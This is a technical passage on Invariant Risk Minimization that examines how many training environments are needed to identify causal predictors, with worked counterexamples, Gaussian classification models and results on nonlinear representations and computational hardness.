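In Example 1, the proof of Theorem 9 can't exclude the rule 2X1, although the program does. The proof doesn't use the condition of Theorem 4, that v is orthogonal to the gradient of the risk in every training environment (v·q_e(x) = 0). For the rules (1 + t)X1, this condition becomes (1 + t)t = 0, which leaves only the causal predictor and zero.

The same fact lowers the general count. For a non-zero v, orthogonality imposes one condition in each environment, m in all. The vectors q_e(x) then lie in the d − 1 dimensions orthogonal to v, and confining them to d − r of those takes (r − 1)(m − d + r) further conditions. The total is

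m + (r − 1)(m − d + r) = (d − r) + r(m − d + r).

This exceeds the d unknowns as soon as m > d − r + 1. So d − r + 2 environments are enough for almost all matrices E[XXᵀ], by the same argument as in Theorem 10. (Orthogonality says nothing about v = 0, but that is a single predictor, and d − r + 1 environments are almost always enough to exclude it at rank r.)

This saves little at high ranks. With 100 inputs and rank 50, it lowers the number of environments needed from 53 to 52. At rank 1, the number falls from 200 to 101 with 100 inputs, and from 4 to 3 with two inputs. Two ellipses can cross at four points, as in the example of Huh and Baidya. A third ellipse must also pass through zero and the causal predictor, but it need not pass through the other two crossings.

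Arjovsky compares IRM with a method that uses labels to identify examples with the same stable features, such as two photographs of one person in different light. That method needs d + 1 matching examples. IRM doesn't need these labels, but it needs "a bit more than d environments", each with enough data to estimate its moments.

Either way, the number of environments needed grows with the number of inputs, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic. One reason for this growth is that IRM uses a weak form of invariance. According to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), if Φ only selects a subset of the inputs and the loss is squared error, IRM's condition reduces to equal regression coefficients in every environment. The paper adds that methods relying on coefficients alone may accept more sets of variables,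 and so may need stronger conditions to identify the causes.

Methods that also compare risks have more equations to work with. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the causal predictor is the one with the lowest risk among linear predictors whose risk is the same in every environment. The theorem's diversity condition has the same purpose as general position, since it requires a system of equations to have only the solution x = 0. But the theorem also assumes that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, which is false in Example 1.

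### The predictor is causal, but Φ may not stay invariant

The proof shows that v equals v*. This doesn't imply the theorem's claim that Φ elicits the invariant predictor in every environment in E_all.

In this example, the gauge is disconnected in both training environments, so X2 is pure noise of variance 1, and s is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Φ is the identity, which keeps both inputs and has rank 2. The best classifier on Φ is (1, 0) in both environments, so Φ is feasible. General position of degree 2 also holds. E[Xε] is zero and E[XXᵀ] is invertible, so q_e(x) is non-zero for every non-zero x, and the formula requires more than one environment, which two satisfy.

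Connecting the gauge, so that X2 = Y + M, is a valid intervention. At s = 10, the best classifier on Φ then becomes (0.091, 0.909), with a risk of 0.909, compared with 10 for (1, 0). Because (1, 0) is no longer optimal on Φ, Φ does not elicit an invariant predictor once this environment is included.

The predictor Y = X1 is unaffected because it is still causal and ignores the gauge. The failure is in Φ, which kept an input that happened to be useless in training. The corrected statement is that v is the causal predictor and the one-dimensional representation v·X elicits it in every environment. For that representation, the calculation with E[Z1ε] = 0 applies wherever the assumptions about Y hold.

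This matters to anyone who keeps Φ and trains a new classifier on it, because only the finished predictor is safe to reuse. If Φ were invariant in every environment, data from almost any single environment would give the same classifier. But when Φ is the identity, a classifier trained after the gauge is repaired would rely mostly on the gauge.

### Nothing in the objective favors a high rank

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that no result ties the rank of Φ to IRM's objective. The theorem assumes a solution of rank r, but IRM searches over representations of every rank and compares them only by risk.

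With 100 inputs and 53 environments in general position of degree 50, every feasible Φ of rank 50 gives the causal predictor. But the program also allows representations of rank 1, for which each environment imposes one equation on v. The 53 environments therefore typically leave a 47-dimensional surface of feasible predictors. The causal predictor lies on this surface but need not have the lowest training risk there.

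Arjovsky and colleagues write that even if the search fixes w at 1 and learns only a one-row Φ, what matters is whether the resulting predictor also has a high-rank decomposition. An analyst can check this for a given v by computing the gradients of its risk in the training environments. If v satisfies the constraint and these gradients span k dimensions, the highest possible rank is d − k. But the objective has no term that rewards a small k.

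The causal predictor also limits the usable rank. Its gradients are multiples of E[Xε], and since ε is independent of Z1, these vectors span at most q dimensions. If they span all q, and d = c + q, the highest usable rank is c. With 100 inputs, a rank of 50 is therefore usable only if at most 50 independent combinations of inputs carry information about ε. The low numbers in the table apply to problems with few spurious features.

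Rosenfeld and colleagues work out the most favorable case, in which Φ recovers exactly Z1 and has rank c. The theorem then requires more than q + 1 + q/c environments, though they give q + q/c, which leaves out the 1. With three stable variables and six spurious ones, the theorem requires 10 environments, while their formula gives 8. For Gaussian classification with the same numbers of variables, they prove a threshold of 7.

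They also point out that the inputs often far outnumber the variables that determine them. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so the theorem would require 853 environments at rank 10, even if only twenty variables determined the picture.

In that situation, the theorem has a further problem if d is larger than c + q. The inputs are then redundant, and some non-zero x satisfies x·X = 0 for every possible input. The predictors v* and v* + x make identical predictions, and the vectors q_e(x) equal −E[Xε], as they do at v*. General position requires these vectors to span more than d − r dimensions. But a Φ of rank r that yields v* must map them all to zero, so they can span at most d − r. These requirements are contradictory, so the theorem covers no feasible Φ. Theorem 10 does not rule this out, because the matrices E[XXᵀ] of redundant inputs are singular, and singular matrices have measure zero.

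If the mixing is exactly linear, removing the redundant directions before running the program reduces d to c + q, and the favorable count applies again. This doesn't work for images, because they are not linear mixtures of a few variables.

### More environments and estimated moments

The theorem assumes exact moments, as do related results. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), for instance, describes how the invariant variables can be identified from finitely many environments when each has unlimited data.

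Sampling error already caused problems for the exact program with two environments, and adding environments doesn't help. Each environment adds an equation in the d coefficients of v, and when the sampling errors are independent, more than d equations typically have no common solution except zero. For 100 inputs at rank 1, the smaller count is 101 environments. An analyst who collects that many and enforces the constraint exactly will get the predictor that always returns zero.

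Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to degrade gently when the data are only approximately invariant, because it is a differentiable function of the covariances. That argument applies to the penalized version, which adds up small violations instead of forbidding them, but not to the exact program in Theorem 9.

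## What happens with too few environments

Theorem 9 gives a number of environments sufficient for the linear problem. Analysts usually have fewer, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Rosenfeld and colleagues show, for a model of classification, that with too few environments some rule that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor. The program therefore doesn't return the invariant predictor.

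### A Gaussian model of classification

In every environment, the label Y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The label then sets the means of two groups of features:

- d_c invariant features z_c, which are Gaussian with mean Y·μ_c and variance σ_c²
- d_e spurious features z_e, which are Gaussian with mean Y·μ_e and variance σ_e²

The values of μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² vary. All features are independent given the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues call z_e "environmental" instead of spurious because Y causes these features in their model. The analyst sees an invertible linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each environment. A linear Φ can undo the mixing, so we can treat Φ as a function of z_c and z_e.

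Suppose Φ has a single output with mean Y·a and variance v. Each unit of this output changes the log-odds of Y by 2a/v, so the best coefficient under logistic loss is 2a/v. The constraint therefore only requires a/v to be the same in every environment. A spurious feature can satisfy the constraint if a and v change in proportion.

### The threshold

Write a linear representation as Φ = Az_c + Bz_e, where A and B are matrices, and let m be the number of training environments. Theorem 5.1 has two parts:

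- If m > d_e and two non-degeneracy conditions hold, every feasible Φ with a non-zero classifier has B = 0, so it ignores the spurious features.
- If m ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, there is a feasible Φ for which B has rank d_e + 1 − m. Its logistic risk and its 0–1 risk are both lower than those of the optimal invariant predictor.

The optimal invariant predictor is the best classifier on all of z_c, with coefficients 2μ_c/σ_c² and constant log(η/(1 − η)). Other representations with B = 0, such as a single invariant feature, are also feasible, but they have higher risk because they use less information. The program returns the optimal invariant predictor if and only if m > d_e (Corollary 5.2).

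The non-degeneracy conditions apply when the mean of one environment is a linear combination of the others, μ_e = Σα_iμ_i. The coefficients must not sum to 1, and the ratio

(σ_e² − Σα_iσ_i²) / (1 − Σα_i)

must differ between at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider these conditions mild, since they expect them to fail only on a set of parameters of measure zero. This is not true when m is exactly d_e + 1, as a calculation below shows.

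### A feasible rule that fails in a new environment

To prove the second part, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a direction p of length 1 that satisfies

p·μ_e = σ_e²μ̃ in every training environment,

with the same number μ̃ throughout. For a given μ̃ these are m linear equations in d_e unknowns, so they have a solution when m ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent. If several directions work, the construction takes the one with the largest μ̃. The feature p·z_e then has mean Y·σ_e²μ̃ and variance σ_e², so its best coefficient is 2μ̃ in every training environment.

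Suppose there are two spurious features, z_1 and z_2, and two environments. The features have mean (1, 0) and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean (0, 1) and variance 2 in the second. The equations require p_1 = μ̃ and p_2 = 2μ̃, so p = (0.447, 0.894) and μ̃ = 0.447. Along p, the spurious signal has mean 0.447 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 0.894 and variance 2 in the second. The best coefficient is 0.894 in both, so the feature along p satisfies the constraint.

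In a third environment with mean (−1, −1) and variance 1, the mean along p is −1.342 and the best coefficient is −2.683. Because the coefficient is negative, the feature now indicates the wrong label, and the analyst could not have foreseen this from the training data.

To see the effect on error rates, add one invariant feature z_c with mean 0.5·Y and variance 1, and let the two labels be equally common. The best coefficient on z_c is 1, and multiplying p by 0.894 gives (0.4, 0.8).

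| Rule (predict the sign of) | Error, first environment | Error, second environment | Error, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_c | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| z_c + 0.4z_1 + 0.8z_2 | 25.1% | 21.0% | 69.9% |
| 0.4z_1 + 0.8z_2 | 32.7% | 26.4% | 91.0% |

The rule in the second row is feasible and makes fewer errors than the invariant rule in both training environments. Its logistic risk is also lower, because it is the best possible classifier on a representation that contains z_c and one more informative feature. So the program can't return the invariant rule, and instead returns the second-row rule or another feasible rule with even lower risk.

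The constraint does exclude the raw features here, because their best coefficients on z_1 and z_2 are 2 and 0 in the first environment and 0 and 1 in the second. The particular mixture of z_1 and z_2 satisfies it.

With fewer environments, Φ can keep more of the spurious features. If a third spurious feature had mean zero in both training environments, Φ could pass it on, and the best classifier would give it a coefficient of zero in both. This is how B reaches rank d_e + 1 − m. With a single environment, every Φ satisfies the constraint with its own best classifier, so the program is the same as ERM.

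### Predictors that use only spurious features

One might hope that the spurious part is a small addition to a mostly invariant rule. Theorem 5.3 shows that it needn't be. Under the same assumptions (m ≤ d_e and linearly independent means), the feature p·z_e alone gives a feasible predictor, and its 0–1 risk is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

σ_eμ̃ > |μ_c|/σ_c and 2σ_eμ̃|μ_c|/σ_c ≥ |log(η/(1 − η))|.

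Both sides of the first inequality are signal-to-noise ratios, so it requires the spurious feature to be more informative than all the invariant features together. The second inequality only excludes very unbalanced labels. In the example, the invariant ratio is 0.5, and the spurious ratio is 0.447 in the first environment and 0.632 in the second. The purely spurious rule is therefore slightly worse than the invariant rule in the first environment and clearly better in the second (last row of the table). Its average error over the two environments is 29.5%, below the invariant rule's 30.9%.

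How often the inequality holds depends on the means. Rosenfeld and colleagues plotted a few toy settings in which it held until the number of environments was on the order of d_e − d_c. It is harder to satisfy if the means are orthogonal, with the same length and variance in every environment. Then σ_eμ̃ equals |μ_e|/σ_e divided by √m. If the spurious features in each environment have three times the signal-to-noise ratio of the invariant ones, the purely spurious rule has lower risk than the invariant one with up to eight environments, but not with nine or more, however large d_e is. The second part of Theorem 5.1 doesn't depend on the inequality, because a rule that adds p·z_e to the invariant features always has lower risk.

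### One environment more than the theorem states

Theorem 5.1 leaves a gap at d_e + 1 environments, although its two parts appear to meet exactly at d_e. The condition on the ratio can't hold at d_e + 1 because, in general position, d_e + 1 vectors in d_e dimensions satisfy only one linear relation, Σc_iμ_i = 0, up to scaling. Whichever environment one writes in terms of the others, the ratio is always Σc_iσ_i²/Σc_i, but the condition requires two different values.

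This affects the conclusion as well as the proof. A rule a·z_c + b·z_e has 1 as its best scaling factor in an environment if

σ_c²|a|² − 2a·μ_c = 2b·μ_e − σ_e²|b|².

The left side is the same in every environment, so the invariant features contribute one unknown, in addition to the d_e coordinates of b. With d_e + 1 environments, there are as many equations as unknowns, and they typically have one solution besides b = 0. This solution is sometimes unattainable, because the left side can't be lower than −|μ_c|²/σ_c², but in other cases it can be attained.

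For example, if a third training environment with mean (1, 1) and variance 4 is added to the two above, the rule 1.25z_c + 0.31z_1 + 0.46z_2 (coefficients rounded) is feasible in all three. Its error rates are 24.8%, 23.1% and 20.2%, against 30.9% for the invariant rule, and its logistic risk is also lower. The program selects it even though there are three environments and only two spurious features. Any variance above 3 in the third environment gives a similar result. If the third environment instead has mean (−1, −1) and variance 1, the extra solution is unattainable and the program returns the invariant rule.

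Corollary 5.2 is therefore wrong at m = d_e + 1, where the outcome depends on the environments. The guarantee begins at m = d_e + 2. This agrees with the last section, where d − r + 2 environments were enough for almost all covariance matrices, with d = d_c + d_e and r = d_c.

With three invariant and six spurious features, the correction raises the threshold from 7 environments to 8, still below the 10 that Theorem 9 requires. The two theorems differ more in scope. Theorem 5.1 covers feasible representations of every rank, so it applies to whatever the program returns, and it also proves failure below the threshold. But it assumes a narrower model, in which the distribution of the invariant features is the same in every environment.

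Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. They chose the parameters so that the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%, then tested on new environments with the spurious means reversed. They trained with the IRM penalty five times, using different environments each time. IRM did about as badly as ERM with up to six environments, but came close to the optimal invariant predictor with more than six.

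Occasionally a run found the invariant solution with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the spurious solution is then a single point, which the optimizer can easily miss. This would also explain success with seven environments even where a spurious solution remains. Training was also unstable, often collapsing to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully. The experiment therefore supports the approximate threshold, but it can't show whether the exact number is seven or eight.

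### Choosing among observed features

Several later results need far fewer environments, some only two or three. Most concern other methods, which either search a smaller set of candidates or require more than the conditional mean to stay the same across environments.

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) searches over subsets of the observed inputs. For a linear rule with coefficients b, its estimator minimizes

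Σ_e E[(Y − b·X)²] + γ Σ_j 1{b_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E[(Y − b·X)X_j])².

The second term penalizes correlation, within each environment, between the prediction error and any input the rule uses. When γ is very large, every input in use must satisfy the normal equations in every environment. This is the constraint of the two-level program when Φ can only select inputs, so this method is the closest to IRM of those in this part.

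With this restriction, two environments are enough to isolate z_c in the worked example, provided the analyst observes z_c, z_1 and z_2 directly. The coefficient on z_1 alone is 2 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and on z_2 alone it is 0 and then 1. Every subset that contains a spurious feature fails, which leaves only z_c. The direction p passed only because a linear Φ can mix z_1 and z_2 in any proportion, which gives infinitely many directions to rule out instead of a finite number of subsets. If the analyst observes only mixtures of the features, the right answer may not be a subset of the observed variables.

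The method has no fixed minimum number of environments, but it assumes that they differ enough to expose the wrong subsets, a condition the paper calls near-minimal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) object in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* that this condition gives an experimenter no guidance on how to produce such differences.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, show what happens when the environments don't differ enough. Their method computes the probability that each subset of features is the invariant one, meaning that the whole distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment. In one simulation, x1 causes Y, Y causes x2, and the first two environments differ only in the mean of x1, much like the river data in which only rainfall changed. Both {x1} and {x1, x2}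 are invariant across these two environments, so the method divides its probability between them. Adding a third environment, in which x2 also depends directly on x1, leaves only {x1} invariant.

In another of their simulations, x1 and x2 both cause Y. The distribution of x2 is the same in the first two environments, so {x1} and {x1, x2} again both pass. It changes in the third environment, and this time only {x1, x2} still passes.

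In both simulations, the two-level program would choose {x1, x2} from the first two environments because that set has the lower risk. This choice is correct in the second simulation but wrong in the first. The third environment helps because it changes something that the first two held fixed, whereas ten more environments that only shifted x1 would not have helped.

### Comparing distributions and risks

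In the Gaussian model, p·z_e satisfied the constraint although its variance given the label was 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. A method that required the feature to have the same distribution given the label in every environment would have rejected it. Two environments with different values of σ_e² would be enough for such a method to reject every linear feature with a spurious part, since the feature's variance given the label is σ_c²|a|² + σ_e²|b|². But the method also rejects true causes whose distribution changes, such as rainfall in Example 1.

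In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study distribution matching in a variant of the Gaussian model. They prove that both ERM and IRM fail if the number of environments grows more slowly than the number of spurious features, d_s. Their algorithm, which matches feature distributions across environments in several rounds, succeeds with high probability with a number of environments proportional to log d_s.

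In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) count the environments needed for a regression problem, much as Theorem 5.1 does. The d inputs consist of a k-dimensional invariant part, which has a standard Gaussian distribution in every environment, and a spurious part equal to μ_e·Y plus noise, where μ_e is a vector for environment e. Y depends linearly on the invariant part. The goal is to find a k-dimensional subspace such that the whole distribution of Y, given the inputs' projection onto it, is the same in every environment. For almost all parameters, this subspace is unique if the differences between the vectors μ_e span all d − k spurious dimensions. The differences between m vectors span at most m − 1 dimensions, so meeting this condition takes at least d − k + 1 environments.

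Zhou and colleagues point out that that number is sufficient but not necessary. By default, their simulations have 20 inputs, four of them invariant, and four environments, while the full-rank condition would require 17 environments. When they increased the differences between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 on their scale, the share of invariant inputs they identified correctly rose from 20% to 100%. The invariant part in these simulations consists of individual inputs, so the task is again to choose among subsets of inputs.

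They also calculate that, if the environments vary in every spurious direction, the sample needed per environment in their model is proportional to k(d − k)/(mγ²), where m is the number of environments and γ measures the largest gap between environments in any spurious input. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the sample needed per environment, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. If μ_e is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant part.

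Wang and colleagues need only two environments, however many inputs there are, because they compare risks. They assume that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment and that each environment adds random disturbances to the inputs. The noise in Y may be correlated with the noise in the inputs, so the inputs and Y may have hidden common causes.

A variant of Example 1 shows why this can work. The river noise has variance 1 in both environments, while rainfall and the gauge's error share a variance v that changes from 1 to 2. The risk of the rule aX1 + bX2 is

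v(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + vb².

Between the two environments, the risk changes by (1 − a − b)² + b². This sum is zero only when both squares are zero, which requires a = 1 and b = 0, so Y = X1 is the only linear rule with equal risks. The single equation therefore determines both coefficients.

Wang and colleagues prove that the causal predictor is the only linear predictor with equal risks across environments if some weighted average of the environments disturbs the inputs more strongly, in every direction, than a weighted average of other environments. Two environments are therefore enough if one is noisier than the other in every direction. Three environments can be too few if each disturbs a different one of three inputs by the same amount, because no weighted average then meets this condition. The linear predictors with equal risks then form four lines through the causal predictor.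 Adding an undisturbed environment leaves the causal predictor as the only solution.

This result doesn't apply to the two-level objective, which doesn't depend on whether risks are equal. It also doesn't cover the original Example 1, where the causal rule's risk differs between the catchments.

### Two auxiliary environments for a whole causal graph

Montagna and Locatello seek the causal graph of all the variables, not just a predictor. They prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the graph, for any number of variables and for nonlinear mechanisms. Earlier results for models this general needed more environments as the number of variables grew.

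The argument compares gradients of the log-density across environments. If the map from the noise terms to the observed variables is invertible, one part of the gradient depends only on the mechanisms. The mechanisms are the same in every environment, so subtracting an auxiliary environment's gradient from the base environment's cancels this part. Dividing the difference for one auxiliary environment by the difference for the other removes a further factor. For a variable with no effects, the resulting ratio depends only on that variable's own noise. The ratio is therefore independent of the variables earlier in the causal order, and a test of independence can recover the order.

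The other assumptions are also strong, since they rule out hidden common causes and require the noise of every variable to change between environments. Example 1 violates the second assumption because the gauge's error has variance 1 in every catchment. The noise in Y must change too, whereas Wang and colleagues need its variance to stay the same. The claim that two environments are enough therefore applies to different data in the two papers, and neither paper's claim is about the two-level objective.

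### How hard the search is

Even when the environments determine the answer, finding it can take too long. Wang and colleagues report that ICP and the estimator of *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* took over half an hour with 25 inputs, which have about 34 million subsets.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* proves that finding an invariant solution in a linear model is NP-hard, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of these algorithms. The proof translates 3SAT into the problem of finding an invariant solution. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. An algorithm that found invariant solutions quickly in every case could therefore solve 3SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The candidates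 are again subsets of inputs, so the result is relevant to the two-level program when Φ can only select inputs.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the same paper proposes a relaxed estimator that is efficient under additional assumptions. Wang and colleagues also avoid the search over subsets. They minimize the largest risk plus a penalty on the gap between the largest and the average risk. They prove that, under their condition, ordinary gradient methods converge to the causal predictor as the penalty and the sample grow. Their problem is not convex, but the disturbances ensure that any point where the gradient is zero is close to the causal predictor.

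Zhou and colleagues prove a different kind of hardness result, for randomly generated problems with only two environments. In their construction, Y depends on one hidden direction that involves only a few of the many inputs. Another input is spurious, and its relation to Y differs between environments. An exhaustive search can find the hidden direction from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a sparse recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume is hard. They note that this assumption doesn't follow from established ones.

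The hard part of this construction is finding the direction that predicts Y among many that are invariant but useless. Comparing the two environments easily exposes the one spurious input. An analyst with a single environment and no spurious input would face the same difficulty, so it has little to do with invariance.

Neither hardness result directly covers the linear program in Theorem 5.1, where Φ can be any matrix. Solving that program means finding real coefficients that satisfy one equation per environment. With fewer environments than the threshold, solving it faster would not help, because its exact solution relies on the spurious features.

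## Nonlinear representations

Theorem 9 assumes that Φ is a matrix, but a neural network that classifies photographs computes a nonlinear function. Arjovsky and colleagues tried and failed to extend their guarantee to nonlinear representations.

### Why the linear proof does not carry over

The linear proof relies on the step E[Φ(X)Y] = ΦE[XY], which is true for any matrix Φ. This step places one vector per environment in the kernel of Φ, which is too small to hold them all if the environments are varied enough. The step fails for a nonlinear Φ. The inputs that a nonlinear Φ maps to zero also don't have to form a linear space, so the argument from the kernel's dimension fails too.

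One could instead estimate how many environments are needed by counting degrees of freedom. With the classifier fixed at 1, each environment contributes one equation. A linear predictor has d coefficients, so roughly d environments are enough. A network can have millions of parameters, and an unrestricted Φ has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Arjovsky and colleagues considered assuming that each new environment removes one degree of freedom, but they report that they could not formulate a "nonlinear general position" and prove that it holds almost everywhere.

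Arjovsky et al. were still optimistic about the nonlinear case, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They believed that in such problems E[Y | Φ(X)] cannot match in two different environments unless Φ extracts the causal invariance. They also expected richer classes of classifiers to need fewer environments, since an unrestricted w adds an equation for every output of Φ.

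### A feasible rule built from one continuous feature

The conjecture fails for continuous features, because Φ can avoid most of these equations by having few outputs. Take the Gaussian model of the last section with equally common labels and a single spurious feature z of variance 1. Its mean is Y in the first environment and 2Y in the second. Define

b(z) = 1 if z lies between 0 and t or below −t, and b(z) = −1 otherwise.

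If the mean of z is μY, then b agrees with the label with probability

F(t − μ) − F(−μ) + F(−t − μ),

where F is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At t ≈ 3.0002 this probability is 0.8186 for both μ = 1 and μ = 2. The reason is that the interval from 0 to 3 is centered on 1.5, so it contains equal shares of two bell curves centered on 1 and 2. The small correction to t accounts for the tail below −t.

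The mean of Y is therefore 0.637 given b = 1 and −0.637 given b = −1 in both environments. So b satisfies the exact constraint even when w can be any function. The constraint also holds if Φ outputs both b and the invariant feature from the last section, which has mean 0.5Y and variance 1. The best rule on the pair has an error rate of 17.1% in both training environments, compared with 30.9% for the invariant feature alone, and a lower risk. The program therefore can't return the invariant predictor.

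In a new environment where z has mean 4Y, b agrees with the label only 15.9% of the time, and the combined rule has an error rate of 71.3%, even though the correlation between z and the label has become stronger.

Adding environments with different positive means doesn't solve the problem. More environments require more switching points in b, but Lyapunov's theorem on the range of a vector measure guarantees that a suitable b exists for any finite number of such environments. Its advantage may shrink as they are added. A reversed environment does help, because if the two means are Y and −Y, z carries no information about the label in the pooled data, and ERM finds the invariant predictor too.

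Colored MNIST avoids this difficulty because its color takes only two values, which leaves few ways to regroup it.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues show a different failure in their Theorem 6.1. They study the penalized objective because a nonlinear Φ makes the exact constraint hard to analyze. They use the Gaussian model with d_e spurious features, and their simplified version sets the variance of these features to 1.

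They draw a ball of radius √(εd_e) around each training mean μ_e and another around its mirror image −μ_e, where ε is any number above 1. In high dimensions, the spurious features of almost every example lie about √d_e from their mean, so the balls contain nearly all the training data. The representation depends on where z_e falls:

- Inside the balls, Φ outputs the invariant features z_c and replaces z_e with zeros.
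- Outside the balls, Φ outputs both z_c and z_e.

The classifier combines the best coefficients for z_c with ERM's coefficients for z_e. The resulting predictor is the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

**On the training data**, it matches the invariant predictor on all but a fraction p of the examples, where p is at most

exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

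With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, that is about four examples in a million. A training set of 10,000 pictures would probably contain none.

The penalty is also tiny. Only examples outside the balls can make the derivative of the risk with respect to the classifier nonzero, so the derivative is at most proportional to p and the penalty, its square, is at most proportional to p². (The published proof treats the derivatives for z_c as exactly zero, which they are not outside the balls, but the same argument bounds them.) If the ERM rule has lower risk outside the balls, it reduces the training risk by an amount proportional to p, which exceeds the weighted penalty for any fixed weight once p is small enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that with many spurious features, this predictor will often have a lower objective value than the invariant one.

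In a distant environment, most examples fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. The environment doesn't have to be very far away. With 100 features, ε = 2 and ten training environments, each ball has a radius of 14.1. If the new mean is 15 away from every training mean and every mirror image, a typical example is √(15² + 100) ≈ 18 away from the nearest of these points, and more than 99% of examples lie outside the balls. The theorem as stated requires a distance of about 39 for this, because its proof overstates the spread of the new examples in any one direction by a factor of √d_e.

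When correlations reverse, the error rate can exceed 97% in an environment far from the training data. This requires the new mean to be a large enough combination of the training means with the sign reversed, and ERM's coefficients to be reasonably good in every training environment. However, an exact reversal of one training environment does no harm, because the reversed mean −μ_e is the center of one of the balls in which the predictor does not use the spurious features.

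Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets Φ memorize the training environments. The construction works even if the training environments are almost identical, so only the overlap between the new environment and the training ones matters.

The theorem does not establish what the exact program returns. The derivative is small but generally not zero, so this predictor is infeasible under the exact constraint. If the spurious features were bounded so that no training example could fall outside the balls, the predictor would be feasible. It would then have the same objective value as the invariant predictor. The rule b is a more serious problem for the exact program because it is feasible and lowers the risk.

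Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM generalizes only if the training environments roughly cover the space of possible environments, in which case ERM would do just as well. The two-feature example with shape and color is an exception. There the program finds the shape rule even though no training environment resembles one with reversed colors, where ERM fails. The training environments in that example do cover the set of inputs, since each contains all four combinations of shape and color.

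### When two environments reveal every invariance

Kamath and colleagues prove that, for the two-feature example, any two environments with different color rates have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. The proof is short for an unrestricted classifier. Suppose a representation merges a set S of inputs into one output, and the mean of Y on S is c in two environments. Let d be the probability of S, and let n be the sum over S of Y times its probability. Then n − cd is zero in both environments. Both n and d are linear functions of β, the rate at which color disagrees with the label, so n − cd is also linear in β. Since it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them.

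Their Proposition 8 extends this from linear to analytic functions. A function is analytic if, near every point, a power series a₀ + a₁h + a₂h² + … gives its exact values, where h is the displacement from that point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. The coefficients of the series depend only on the function's behavior near the point, so on a connected domain, even a very short stretch of an analytic function determines the rest. If the function is constant on that stretch, it is constant on the whole domain. A continuous curve that is flat up to some point and then starts to rise is therefore not analytic.

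The proposition assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and targets, and that a parameter θ determines the environment. This parameter can be a vector and ranges over a connected open set. If the probability of each input-target pair is an analytic function of θ, then for almost every choice of two or more training environments, a predictor is invariant across them exactly when it is invariant across the whole family of environments.

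In the proof, the mean of Y on a set S of inputs is n(θ)/d(θ). It is the same in environments θ₁ and θ₂ when

n(θ₁)d(θ₂) − n(θ₂)d(θ₁) = 0.

The left side is analytic in the pair (θ₁, θ₂), so it is either zero for every pair or zero only on a set of pairs of measure zero. In the first case, S has the same mean in every environment. In the second, almost every pair reveals the difference in means. Since a finite number of inputs has finitely many subsets, the exceptional pairs for all these subsets together still have measure zero.

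Some pairs of environments are exceptions. For example, if color disagrees with the label at the rate 0.2 + 0.1 sin θ, then θ and π − θ give the same environment, so the pair provides no more information than one environment alone.

This result largely confirms the conjecture of Arjovsky and colleagues when there are finitely many inputs. If Y is binary and its probability given its parents is fixed, the joint probabilities are polynomials in the distribution of the parents and the distribution of the other inputs given Y and the parents. Almost any two environments in this very large family are enough to identify all its invariances. As with Theorem 10, the exceptions have measure zero but include ordinary cases, such as two environments that differ only in the weather.

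Two environments are enough only if the classifier is unrestricted. If w can only rescale its input, Kamath and colleagues need a set of training environments with positive measure, and therefore uncountably many environments. There are then infinitely many candidate predictors, and the union of infinitely many exceptional sets of measure zero can have positive measure.

### Why continuity is not enough

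Proposition 7 shows what can go wrong without analyticity. In its example, θ runs from 0 to 1 and changes the two-feature data in two stages:

| Range of θ | Shape disagrees with label | Color disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 10% throughout | rises from 0% to 30% |
| 1/4 to 1 | rises from 10% to 100% | 30% throughout |

The environments change continuously with θ. An analyst who trains on all of the uncountably many environments with θ below 1/4 finds that shape has a perfectly stable relation to the label. At θ = 1/2, shape disagrees with the label 40% of the time, and near θ = 1 it is almost always wrong. Analyticity excludes this family because the disagreement rate for shape is constant at first and then starts to rise. If shape causes Y, the second stage changes the mechanism of Y, so its environments would not be valid interventions.

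In practice, however, analyticity is a weak safeguard. Suppose shape disagrees with the label at the rate 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(−100(θ − 0.6))). This function is analytic and rises from 10% to nearly 100% around θ = 0.6, but for every θ below 1/4 it differs from 10% by less than 10⁻¹⁵. By Proposition 8, two environments are almost always enough to detect the instability, but only for someone who knows the probabilities exactly.

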